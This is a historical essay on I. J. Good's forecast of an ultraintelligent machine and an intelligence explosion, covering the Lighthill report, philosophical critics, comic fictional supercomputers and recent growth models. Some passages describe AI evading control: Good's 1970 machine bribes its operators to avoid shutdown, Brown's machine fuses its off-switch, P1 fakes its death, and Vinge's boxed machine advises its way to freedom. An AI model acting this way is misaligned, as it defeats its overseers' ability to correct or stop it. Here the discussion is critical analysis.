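Lighthill counted programs that played chess or stacked simulated blocks as robots. He doubted that such work linked automation with models of the brain, and without that link artificial intelligence would be two unrelated subjects. He predicted that within 25 years automation would become part of engineering and the brain models part of biology. Good's machine would not have fit neatly into either field, since Good wanted to use a theory of the brain to build something useful.

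In the report, Lighthill also blamed the disappointing results of so many projects on what he called the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program has *n* choices at each step and looks *r* steps ahead, it faces *n*ʳ paths. The table uses 30 choices at each step, roughly the number in a chess position, and a computer that checks a million paths a second.

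| Steps ahead | Paths | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | Just under a second |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | Nearly 8 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

A computer a thousand times as fast could look eight steps ahead in 11 minutes, which is only two steps further. A computer a million times as fast would gain only four. A program can look further ahead by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb that discards most of the choices. If it considered only the three best moves at each step, it would have 59,049 paths to check at ten steps and would finish in less than a tenth of a second. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but pointed out that people had supplied them. In chess, he thought, the intelligence was the programmer's, and the computer contributed only speed and reliability. Programs without such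 help did badly, and he thought a general-purpose intelligence was "as remote as ever".

This is a serious problem for the intelligence explosion, which depends on the size of each gain, though Lighthill did not make that connection. If designing a machine is largely a search among possibilities, a much faster designer may search only slightly further, and the gains could shrink until they hardly mattered. Good had met the same difficulty in his theory of memory and proposed grouping related words to address it. Lighthill complained that people had to supply such shortcuts, but his complaint would not apply to a network that could learn them for itself.

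In his reply, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, agreed that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics, but he saw no proof that it was impossible. He said that B should stand for basic research, because most of the new ideas came from it. He thought the wild forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of the work, since a handful of scientists could hardly match in 25 years what evolution had done in a million. But he admitted that much of the British work was about seven years behind the American.

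The other replies show that British researchers were badly divided. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities. Longuet-Higgins thought the subject was valuable mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, and he suggested the name "cognitive science" for that kind of work. He worked at Edinburgh alongside Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence there and wrote the angriest reply. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), their groups were already quarrelling over administrative duties and access to computers. Michie objected that Lighthill had put computer chess in B and robots that pack parcels in A. Yet Agar found that Michie himself had divided the subject in a very similar way in a survey for the same council, with two main areas and a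 doubtful bridge between them.

### The debate and McCarthy's reply

The BBC series *Controversy* televised the argument in June 1973. *How to fail and be successful* (Di Tomaso, 2021) describes the programme as a trial, with Lighthill as the accuser and three researchers as the defendants: Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the field's founders.

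McCarthy drew an analogy with turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, which belonged to Lighthill's own subject. Scientists had studied it for a hundred years without fully understanding it, so McCarthy argued that slow progress was no reason to abandon a problem. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled being "completely floored" when Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC left the exchange out, but McCarthy thought viewers should have seen it because it showed how readily Lighthill would give up on a science. Other researchers kept working on turbulence and made considerable advances.

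McCarthy objected in his written reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, that the three categories had no place for the field's main work, the study of problem solving for its own sake, whether neurons or transistors did it. Chess, for example, seems to require a player to look ahead, whatever the player is made of. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it.

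McCarthy also conceded faults in the field. He complained that researchers would publish the new things their computers did without explaining how the programs worked. He regretted that inventors of general methods had published predictions with dates, and he called the field "only moderately successful" so far. When Lighthill complained that chess programs played no better than a good club player, McCarthy replied that he stood to lose a £250 bet if they had not improved on that by 1978. He lost the bet that year when the Scottish chess master David Levy, with whom he had made it, beat the best program in a match. In 1990 McCarthy thought that machines might take between five and 500 years to match people in every field, a range that allows for Good's deadline but gives it no particular support.

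### Did the report stop the money?

Writers on the history of AI often blame Lighthill for an "AI winter" in the 1970s, a period of reduced funding and confidence. The case is fairly strong for Britain. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that funding for basic research "dried up quickly". Chilton Computing records a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a review in 1982 led to a large new government programme.

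Historians have more doubts about Lighthill's independence and his influence abroad. Agar shows that the Science Research Council steered him at the outset, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The computing historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. He finds it unclear whether the report had much effect elsewhere. In 1973 the US Congress barred the Defense Department's research agency from funding work without a direct military use, and Haigh notes that this alone would have made money harder to get.

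Haigh also counted the members of SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the main American computing society. It had 1,241 in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership measures interest, not funding, and is weak evidence about Edinburgh, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. McCarthy thought that the report had probably done little harm except to Britain's ability to compete. Lighthill denied even that harm, and in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh.

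### Should anyone want it?

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the best case for caution before Good's long paper appeared. He accepted that machines could outdo their makers, and in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) he pointed to draughts programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. He worried that a machine might act faster than people could understand what it was doing. In his example, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he does not realize he should have stopped it until six months' worth of unsaleable bottles have piled up.

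Wiener then compared intelligent machines with slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help and also completely obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagined a clever Greek slave dominating a less intelligent Roman master. The same problem applies to Good's condition that the machine be docile. Good could answer that obedience depends on what a machine wants, not on how clever it is, so a very intelligent machine might still wish to serve. But he never explained how to design a machine with that motivation. By 1970 he was describing a machine that gets its way by giving advice, much as Wiener's slave does.

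Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected for a different reason. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. ELIZA understood nothing, and he was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to use such programs for treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that however intelligent machines became, people should not give them certain tasks. A judge or a therapist needs to understand another person's life, and he thought that only someone who has lived a human life can do that.

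McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and found it moralistic and incoherent. A milder reply is that people already accept decisions from judges who know little about lives like theirs, and might prefer a machine that made fewer mistakes. Weizenbaum could answer that counting mistakes requires a right answer that someone can check, and that courts and marriages often raise questions without one.

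If Weizenbaum was right, an ultraintelligent machine is still possible, because he objects to using it. But if people should refuse its judgment on the most important questions, it would be worth less than Good estimated. In 1962 Good had expected machines to offer political and economic advice, and much of the megakeynes depended on people acting on what the machine told them. The machine might still cure diseases and design better machines, and one country's refusal would not prevent another from building it.

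### Would it really think?

The American philosopher John Searle accepted, for the sake of argument, that a program might perform perfectly. In his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, identifying the symbols only by their shapes, and passes back other symbols that are excellent answers. The people outside think he knows Chinese, but he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running the right program is never enough by itself for understanding.

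Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, work outdoors and still understand no Chinese. His opponents thought that this assumed what he had to prove, because a man who had memorized such a system might contain a second understanding that he could not report. Other critics suggested a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, which is close to what Good had priced at 100 billion dollars. Searle replied that a man could simulate the neurons with water pipes and valves, and that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He allowed that an artificial machine might think if it reproduced whatever in the brain causes understanding.

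Searle's argument does not rule out the machine Good described, because Good defined it only by what it can do. Searle assumes that his room performs as well as a Chinese speaker, and a similar room could design machines. If its designs were better than any engineer's, the next machine would be better too, even if nothing in the room understood engineering. A defender of Searle could reply that understanding is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine without it has not surpassed people in all of them. The machine would then not count as "ultraintelligent", but the intelligence explosion would be no slower.

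Searle's argument counts against Good's theory of meaning, which says a statement's meaning is its effect on later thoughts. The symbols in the Chinese room have such effects, but Searle would say they mean nothing to the man who handles them. The argument also bears on Good's "zombie world" of 1970, because such a world would result if machines that only imitated minds replaced people.

### Whom the critics were answering

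Most of the critics had other opponents in mind.

| Critic | Whose claims | If the critic is right |
|---|---|---|
| Bowden, 1962 | Anyone who wanted to build a machine with human intelligence | The first machine may not pay for itself |
| Wiener, 1960 | People who thought machines must always stay under control | The machine may come, but not the docility |
| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972 | Newell, Simon and others who wrote rule-based programs | The machine must work more like a brain |
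| Lighthill, 1973 | Researchers seeking public money, and hopeful letter writers | The machine will not come in the twentieth century |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Colleagues who wanted computers to replace human judgment | The machine is possible, but people should limit its use |
| Searle, 1980 | People who held that a suitable program is a mind | The machine may have no mind |

Lighthill came closest to addressing Good's forecast. He reported that "able and respected scientists" had written to him about machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He did not name them, and although he thanked Good among 51 people, that does not show that Good was one of these scientists. Lighthill answered that earlier predictions had failed, and that students of the subject generally thought it unrealistic to expect general systems able to learn from a large store of knowledge before the century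 ended. He refused to speculate about anything later, so he did not discuss what a machine would do after surpassing human intelligence.

Good answered Bowden, but none of these critics made the intelligence explosion the target of a sustained reply.

The sharpest technical doubt about Good's design came from McCarthy, a defender of artificial intelligence. In his reply to Lighthill, he dismissed Hebb's cell assemblies, the starting point of Good's theory of the brain. He wrote that twenty years of programming machines to learn had made it implausible that assemblies would learn much without some additional organization, and that nobody now believed the gaps in Hebb's ideas could be filled without adding something much larger than the original work. McCarthy did not mention Good, who had tried to add some of that organization with subassemblies and a control centre to regulate the cortex.

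## How the all-knowing computer became comic material

Bowden objected to thinking machines with a joke, and Good joked about them too, though he expected to see them built. In the 1962 chapter, Good wrote that if the machines gave sensible advice in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", people would at last have "an effective *deus ex machina*". He used the Latin phrase, meaning "god from the machine", almost literally, since his god would be a machine. It refers to ancient plays in which a crane lowered a god onto the stage to resolve the plot.

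### Good's own jokes

Good's joke about the boxes has a serious point, because people often judge advice by how important the adviser looks. They might obey a foolish machine in a grand cabinet over a wise one in a dull cabinet. His scheming machine of 1970 would exploit this weakness. His cry "Oracles of the world unite!", adapted from the slogan of the *Communist Manifesto*, also has a serious proposal behind it, to merge the American and Russian machines.

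The rest of the book made it harder to tell Good's jokes from his predictions. His chapter predicts that robots will cause unemployment, and right after it comes a short item on automation by Oliver Selfridge, who proposed treating unemployment as a job. Selfridge argued that being unemployed was harder work than most and so deserved higher pay, and that if the pay were high enough, people would give up half of it to be allowed to work. Someone who read the two pieces together could easily have taken them as the same kind of joke.

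Good's joking tone probably did his forecast little harm. Bowden, Lighthill and the other critics objected to the cost of the machine, the methods or the timetable, not to Good's humor. People who mock him today usually quote his plainest sentences. The jokes may even have helped, since "megakeynes" is easier to remember than a sum in pounds. They did make the forecast read more like science fiction, but Good wrote in the 1965 paper that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

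### Brown's machine and Jones's

The American writer Fredric Brown had already joked about a computer becoming God in *Answer* (Brown, 1954). In the story, an engineer called Dwar Ev throws a switch that joins the computers of 96 billion planets into one. His colleague Dwar Reyn asks it whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

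Brown was making fun of the builders, who prepare the gold and the cameras but don't think about turning the machine off until it has answered. In Clarke's version in *Playboy*, the machine protects its power supply before it speaks, while Brown's has no need to plan ahead. Both versions make Turing's remedy of switching off the power look useless against a machine that can act faster than its owners.

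Brown's story is closer to the merger Good described in 1962 than to his intelligence explosion, though Good hoped for a better result. Brown's machine becomes powerful because people connect it to other machines, and it never designs a better one.

Readers have not always taken *Answer* as a joke. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch found the story foreboding. He set it beside Good's definition and *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines that outthink people. The story fits on one typewritten page, so Brown never has to show life under the new god, and readers can find the ending funny or frightening.

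The British novelist D. F. Jones treated the same danger seriously and at length in *Colossus* (1966), the basis for the 1970 film. In lukeprog's summary, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines improves itself enough to take control of the planet. Brown had left out this self-improvement. Jones also used the two countries Good had chosen for his summit joke, though they were an obvious choice during the Cold War.

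In the same year a writer named Cade made a similar case as a serious prediction. Cade argued that a government that limited what its machine knew would get worse advice, but one that told it everything would in effect hand over the country. Any nation that handed over control would soon dominate the others, so sooner or later one would do it. Each government in Cade's argument has a sensible reason for taking the next step, even without a malicious machine or a careless engineer, which makes the prediction much less funny than Dwar Ev's ceremony.

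Threatening computers remained popular after comic ones arrived. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program breaks into other computers, finds ways to make itself more intelligent and fakes its own death to grow in secret.

### Deep Thought's perfect answer

The best-known comic supercomputer is Deep Thought. According to British Comedy Guide's *The Hitchhiker's Guide To The Galaxy*, listeners first heard it on 29 March 1978, in the fourth episode of Douglas Adams's series for BBC Radio 4. In Adams's 1979 novel, *The Hitch Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a race of hyperintelligent beings who are tired of arguing about the meaning of life build a computer the size of a small city and ask it for the answer to life, the universe and everything. It thinks for seven and a half million years and announces, "Forty-two." When they protest, it tells them that it has checked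 the answer thoroughly and that they have never known what the question is.

Adams was mocking the people who asked Deep Thought for an answer. The machine is obedient and truthful, and within the story its answer is correct, so a machine could meet Good's condition that it be docile and still be no help. The joke counts against Good's 1982 suggestion of leaving the problems of philosophy to an ultraintelligent machine, because people who cannot say what they want to know may not recognize the solution.

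Good's own theory, in which the meaning of a statement lies in its effect on later thoughts, gives the same result. The answer forty-two would mean a great deal to someone who knew the question but almost nothing to someone with no question in mind. The second person is about as likely to have any given thought after learning that the answer is forty-two as after learning that it is not.

Adams also included the step on which Good's argument depends, a machine designing a greater machine. Deep Thought introduces itself as the second greatest computer in the universe, which upsets its programmers, who had designed it to be the greatest. It explains that a greater computer will come and that Deep Thought will have to design it, though it says it is not worthy to calculate its successor's workings. Real designers also often build things whose behaviour they can't work out in advance. Ashby,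 for example, could not say which settings would steady his Homeostat.

The comedy comes largely from how slowly the computers work. Deep Thought takes seven and a half million years to finish its first job, and its successor, the Earth, has to run for another ten million to find the question. Clarke expected a new generation of machines every few months. At two generations a year, there would be fifteen million of them before Deep Thought finished. In the radio episode, alien Vogons demolish the Earth five minutes before it can deliver the question, and two of the beings who commissioned it, who appear on Earth as mice, can't be bothered to build another. Moravec and Sinclair had argued that nobody could stop the improvement of machines, but in Adams's story it stops because the customers lose interest.

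Another joke is about how much a mind can learn by thinking alone. Before anyone connects its data banks, Deep Thought starts from "I think therefore I am" and deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax. No real machine could do this, because logic alone can't establish that anybody invented rice pudding. The same limit applies to an intelligence explosion, because a machine that designs better machines may still have to wait for experiments.

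Two philosophers then burst in and demand that the machine be switched off because it threatens their jobs. Deep Thought points out that they can get rich by disagreeing in public about what the answer will be, and they leave delighted. The machine in Good's 1970 article uses much the same method, avoiding being switched off by recommending high pay for its operators. Deep Thought also has the impressive box that Good wanted, a console on an enormous executive desk of "ultramahagony" with a red leather top. There is no evidence that Adams had read Good, and both men may have independently noticed how people respond to money and expensive furniture.

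Adams also made fun of ordinary computers. His opening page describes human beings as so primitive that they still think digital watches are a good idea. In *The Mighty Micro*, Evans counted such watches among the signs of a coming revolution.

Most people who know the joke know only the number. Scientific American has published an article on how forty-two came to interest mathematicians as well as Adams's fans, and a contributor to Philosophy Now's *Don't Panic It's the Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* used the answer to illustrate Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy. The part of the scene closest to Good's argument, about a greater computer to come, is the most easily lost in retelling. A Romanian university's computer science site reprints the scene as a parable, *The Answer to Life, The Universe, and Everything*, but the abridged text omits the exchange about the second greatest computer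 and ends before Deep Thought offers to design a better one. LitCharts' study guide *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to the Galaxy* keeps the exchange but calls the future computer Deep Thought's "predecessor".

### Holly, the genius who cannot count

*Red Dwarf*, a BBC television comedy by Rob Grant and Doug Naylor, began in 1988. The ship's computer, Holly, whose name plays on HAL's, has spent three million years alone in space and has become, in his own words, "a bit peculiar". Deep Thought's statements are reliable even when they are useless, but Holly's may be wrong.

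In an episode that the BBC broadcast on 22 February 1988, Holly says that he has an IQ of 6,000, the same as 6,000 PE teachers (Ganymede & Titan, a fan site, gives the line). The joke treats intelligence as something that people can add up, at one point per teacher. But an IQ compares one person with the rest of the population. The average is 100, and on the usual scale one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points. Holly would be

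(6,000 − 100) ÷ 15 ≈ 393

standard deviations above average. If scores follow the usual bell curve, only about one person in a billion is even six above, so 6,000 does not measure anything. Ashby's joke about an IQ of a million used the same kind of number. Good's definition avoids the problem by comparing what the machine can do with what people can do.

Holly also falls short of his claim when compared with people. In the *Red Dwarf* episode "Queeg", according to British Comedy Guide, he nearly kills Dave Lister, the last surviving crew member, by giving him wrong instructions for connecting two high-voltage cables. A stern backup computer called Queeg takes over and, according to TV Tropes (a website where fans catalogue storytelling devices), claims that Holly's IQ is really six. After a few days of Queeg's tyranny, the crew want Holly back, and Holly reveals that he invented Queeg as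 a practical joke. Ryan's P1 also deceived people about itself, but it did so to grow in secret, while Holly only wanted to amuse himself and teach the crew a lesson.

In "White Hole", which the BBC broadcast in March 1991, the crew try to restore the intelligence of Holly, by then played by Hattie Hayridge, with a process that shortens a computer's life. Holly's IQ rises further than they intended, to more than 12,000, but she has only three minutes left to run, so she shuts herself down. This is a comic version of the objection that each gain in intelligence may take more resources than the last. When the crew wake her to ask for help, she works out how to knock a planet into the white hole. Lister ignores her calculations, relies on his skill at pool, and succeeds.

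The 2020 special *The Promised Land* is a comedy, but its clever Holly is a threat, like the computer in *Colossus*. Lister restores him from a backup disc, and Holly, fully intelligent again, decides that the ship no longer serves the company and sets about destroying it. The crew save themselves by tricking him into loading the old Holly's memories, which make him senile and friendly again.

### Which jokes bear on Good's argument

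The table sorts the jokes by what people are laughing at.

| People laugh at | Examples | Bearing on Good's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Grand claims | Holly's IQ of 6,000, Deep Thought's contempt for other computers | Little, because Good's machine has to do the work and not just boast |
| Useless answers | Forty-two | Counts against the value he put on the machine, but not against the explosion |
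| Everyday computers that fail | Holly's wiring instructions, the billion-dollar bills of the 1960s | Little, unless a machine passes its mistakes on to the next one |
| People losing control | Brown's fused switch, the philosophers' quick surrender | Supports his warnings |

Jokes about failing computers are the most common kind in everyday life, but the weakest as an argument. A wrong gas bill shows that somebody wrote a poor billing program, not how a machine that nobody has built yet would perform. The jokes do suggest one difficulty, which is that mistakes could accumulate as each machine in Good's series designs the next. If each machine had a 99 per cent chance of designing its successor without a serious mistake, and no later machine corrected one, the chance of a hundred sound designs in a row would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A much cleverer machine might find the earlier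 mistakes, but only if its goals still led it to look for them.

Writers also had a practical reason to make these computers funny, because they can't give a machine cleverer lines than they can think of themselves. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel a concrete effect of the idea, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. Comedy lets writers avoid the problem. Adams has Deep Thought think offstage for millions of years, and Grant and Naylor make their genius computer senile.

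None of these jokes depends on knowing Good's term. Brown wrote before Good coined it, Adams calls Deep Thought a "super computer", and Holly introduces himself as the ship's computer. The jokes make fun of talking supercomputers in general. It is unclear whether newspaper humorists or cartoonists of the time also made fun of the words "ultraintelligent machine".

### Mockery that names Good

Some people on the web now make fun of Good directly. In flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blogger noticed that Good's paper on machines that would make typists unnecessary thanked a Mrs Euthie Anthony for the arduous task of typing it. The blogger called the ultraintelligent machine "mommy-tech", a product of men who leave home and then build machines to do what their mothers did for them. In a sharper criticism, the blogger wrote that the word "docile" was reminiscent of men who feared what women might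 do with an education. Wiener had raised a related worry with his example of a clever slave. The blogger also took Good to mean that machines gain intelligence at people's expense, but Good wrote only that human intelligence would be "left far behind", which does not imply that it would decline.

Other writers mock the forecasts as a group. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) calls the history of such predictions "entertaining" and argues that they take time and money from more useful work. One of its examples is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2014 prediction that by 2029 computers would be able to do everything a person can, including tell a joke. The article appeared eight years before that date, so it was early to count the prediction as a failure.

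Boys Who Cried AI, which names no author, lists 34 predictions by well-known people. It marks 20 of them, including Good's, as closed and explains why each was wrong. The title comes from the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which a wolf does come in the end. The list is a useful example of ridicule but an unreliable source of facts. Its entry on Good places him at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, but in 1965 he held research posts in Oxford, as History of Information notes. The entry also cuts off his sentence halfway, omitting the claim, which Vinge quoted, that the machine would be the last invention people need make.

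A larger fault is that the list allows only two verdicts on a finished prediction, though Good had stated a probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. No ultraintelligent machine existed by 2000, so Good would score 0.26 if "more probable than not" meant 51 per cent, and 0.98 if it meant 99 per cent. A forecaster with no opinion who answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. Good's forecast was therefore somewhere between slightly worse than no opinion and very bad, but he never gave the exact probability needed to score it. Open Philanthropy reviewed his 1959 forecast without mockery and quoted both the range of years and the condition he had attached.

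The compilers have also added deadlines to predictions that had none. They give Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, until 2026 for a 2023 remark that jobs would "definitely" go away, although the words they quote mention no year. The entry has some basis, since he later said that he had been wrong about how soon entry-level office jobs would disappear. Good's entry needed no added deadline, because his own sentence sets the end of the twentieth century as the limit.

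## The view that Good was early rather than wrong

Boys Who Cried AI closed Good's entry because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good's defenders accept this, but reply that he had made two claims and that only the first could be tested by 2000. He forecast that somebody would probably build the machine by then, and nobody did. He also argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Nobody could test that argument, because no such machine existed.

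### What a missed date refutes

The reply is correct, but "early" also implies that the machine is still coming, and a missed date is some evidence against that. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave the machine a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2000, a 20 per cent chance of arriving later and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. Once 2000 has passed without the machine, the two remaining possibilities are equally likely, so the chance of "never" has risen to 50 per cent, although nobody has found a mistake in Good's reasoning. Someone who began with 2 per cent on "never" and 38 per cent on "later" would now put only 5 per cent on "never". How much the missed date matters therefore depends on how likely "never" seemed at the start.

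A defender can keep saying that Good was early, however much time passes. The defence is stronger if it comes with a new date or a description of what the world would look like if Good were wrong, and Vernor Vinge gave both.

### Vinge's new deadline

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He quoted Good's definition and forecast, and argued from steady improvements in hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not passed yet.

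Vinge also allowed more routes to superhuman intelligence than Good had. Large computer networks might "wake up", biologists might improve the human brain, or people might work so closely with computers that the pair would count as superhuman. Because any of these would fulfil Vinge's forecast, it is harder to declare a failure than Good's.

Vinge then asked what people would see if no such event were on the way, either because single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed or because critics such as Searle were right. In that case, he thought, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The computing power behind AI has kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train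 leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. But much of that growth came from buying more chips, and Vinge was writing about the performance of the hardware itself.

Vinge complained that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His complaint is fair to the two passages he quoted, both from Good's 1965 paper, but less fair to Good's work as a whole. Good had briefly named the extermination of the human race as a possible outcome in his 1959 lecture, and in 1970 he described a takeover in detail. Vinge knew at least one other piece by Good, since he mentions Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you.

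Vinge did not think people could keep such a machine under control. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and examining their results before using them. Vinge described this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution." To explain why he doubted it would work, he imagined being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than he did. A year for him would be about 32 seconds for them, and within a few years of his own time he would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

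### The argument without the date

Later writers repaired Good's argument but were vaguer about the timing. In a 2010 article in a philosophy journal, Chalmers predicted human-level AI before long, by which he meant "within centuries". He expected more-than-human intelligence within decades after that, and far greater intelligence within decades more. All this assumed that no "defeaters" intervened, such as a disaster, a decision to stop, or a lack of interest in continuing. A forecast that allows centuries will not soon miss its date, as Good's did in 2000, but it is also much less informative.

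More usefully, Chalmers stated the assumption that Good had left out. An explosion needs each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Otherwise the gains fade away. He thought the assumption plausible but knew it could fail.

Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the timeline of early ideas under the name lukeprog, and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute helped to recover the part of Good's work that Vinge had passed over. Their 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion was apparently the first article to cite Good's 1970 paper for what he wrote about superintelligent machines. The Singularity Institute, a research group on the risks of AI, was roughly the kind of association that Good had proposed. An abstract for an earlier version, in Salamon and Bostrom's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), credits Good with the term and forecasts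 only that broadly human-level AI "may" appear this century. It describes machines that far surpass humanity as a whole, whereas Good had required only that they surpass any one person.

The abstract's other author, Nick Bostrom, brought the subject to a wide public in 2014 with *Superintelligence*. He described the speed of an explosion as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of the next improvement

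If the effort doubles while the next step becomes three times as hard, progress slows to two thirds of its former speed. If the machine itself supplies most of the effort, the effort grows with every success, and whether progress speeds up depends on how fast the difficulty grows. Bostrom spent most of the book on what people should do if effort grows faster than difficulty, which Good had covered in one clause about a docile machine.

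### Hard ideas and slow experiments

In most fields the denominator has grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues measure this by how much a 1 per cent improvement in a technology speeds up later improvements. If later improvements come more than 1 per cent faster, growth accelerates by itself. If they come less than 1 per cent faster, growth slows unless people do ever more research. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and answer that it may not, because ideas may become harder to find or some part of the process may hold up the rest.

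Unlike better wheat, a better AI system can help to design its successor. This adds a second feedback loop to the first, and the two together may pass the threshold even if neither does alone. But the second loop can stall. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that part becomes a hundred times as efficient, the whole process still needs 50.5 per cent of the computing it needed before, so its overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt".

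Growth is also limited by the time each generation of machines takes to produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord starts from Good's paragraph and asks how long that is. If each generation takes three months, there can be only four in a year. If each is ten times as capable as the last, the year brings a 10,000-fold gain, which is enormous but finite. If the generations instead take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, any number of them fit into a year, and even a small fixed gain each time adds up without limit. Ord concludes that growth towards infinity is impossible unless the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero, and that it is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

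This matters less for Good's forecast than it may seem. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity, and Good said only that human intelligence would be "left far behind". A 10,000-fold gain would do that. Writers in 2026 define "explosion" differently, so their verdicts can't be compared directly. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time, while Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for years of progress compressed into months or less.

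Experiments also need computing power. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the models grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can sometimes predict a large model's behaviour from small ones, but some methods work only at full scale. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and new text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. Local opposition can also limit new computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that it stopped in the first three months of 2026.

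### Is intelligence one quantity?

These calculations all put a single number on how capable a machine is. Good avoided this by comparing the machine with people in every intellectual activity, but his argument still depends on design ability rising together with the rest. Chalmers also tried to avoid it, arguing that an explosion needs only some capacity that helps to produce more of itself, plus other abilities that rise along with it. Sceptics deny that the other abilities would rise in this way.

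Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" ability, which helps to improve AI systems, from "broad" ability, which matters to the rest of the economy. Because only narrow ability feeds back into AI development, AI might speed up quickly at work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and advance slowly at everything else. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Tom Reed goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), disputing the inference that general superintelligence will arrive soon after machines take over AI research. He argues that nobody becomes good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that only slow contact with the real world provides one. If he is right, a system that stayed in its data centre would become extremely good at tests and not much else. His critics can answer that a good enough learner would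 need less of that contact, as a clever student needs fewer examples.

Ord raises a different difficulty, which is that recent models of an intelligence explosion mostly track how efficiently an AI system runs, because efficiency is much easier to measure than intelligence. Doubling a system's efficiency gives its owner twice as many workers, but they are no cleverer. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and notes that a true intelligence explosion still lacks a model. He treats the efficiency version as a lower bound, since the machines could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent. Vinge had asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

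A narrow explosion could therefore come without ever producing an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense.

### What the laboratories report

For most of this history people argued without data, but since 2025 AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research the machines do. The table shows the figures that Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues rely on most. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the leading AI companies, and METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

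| What changed | Figures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
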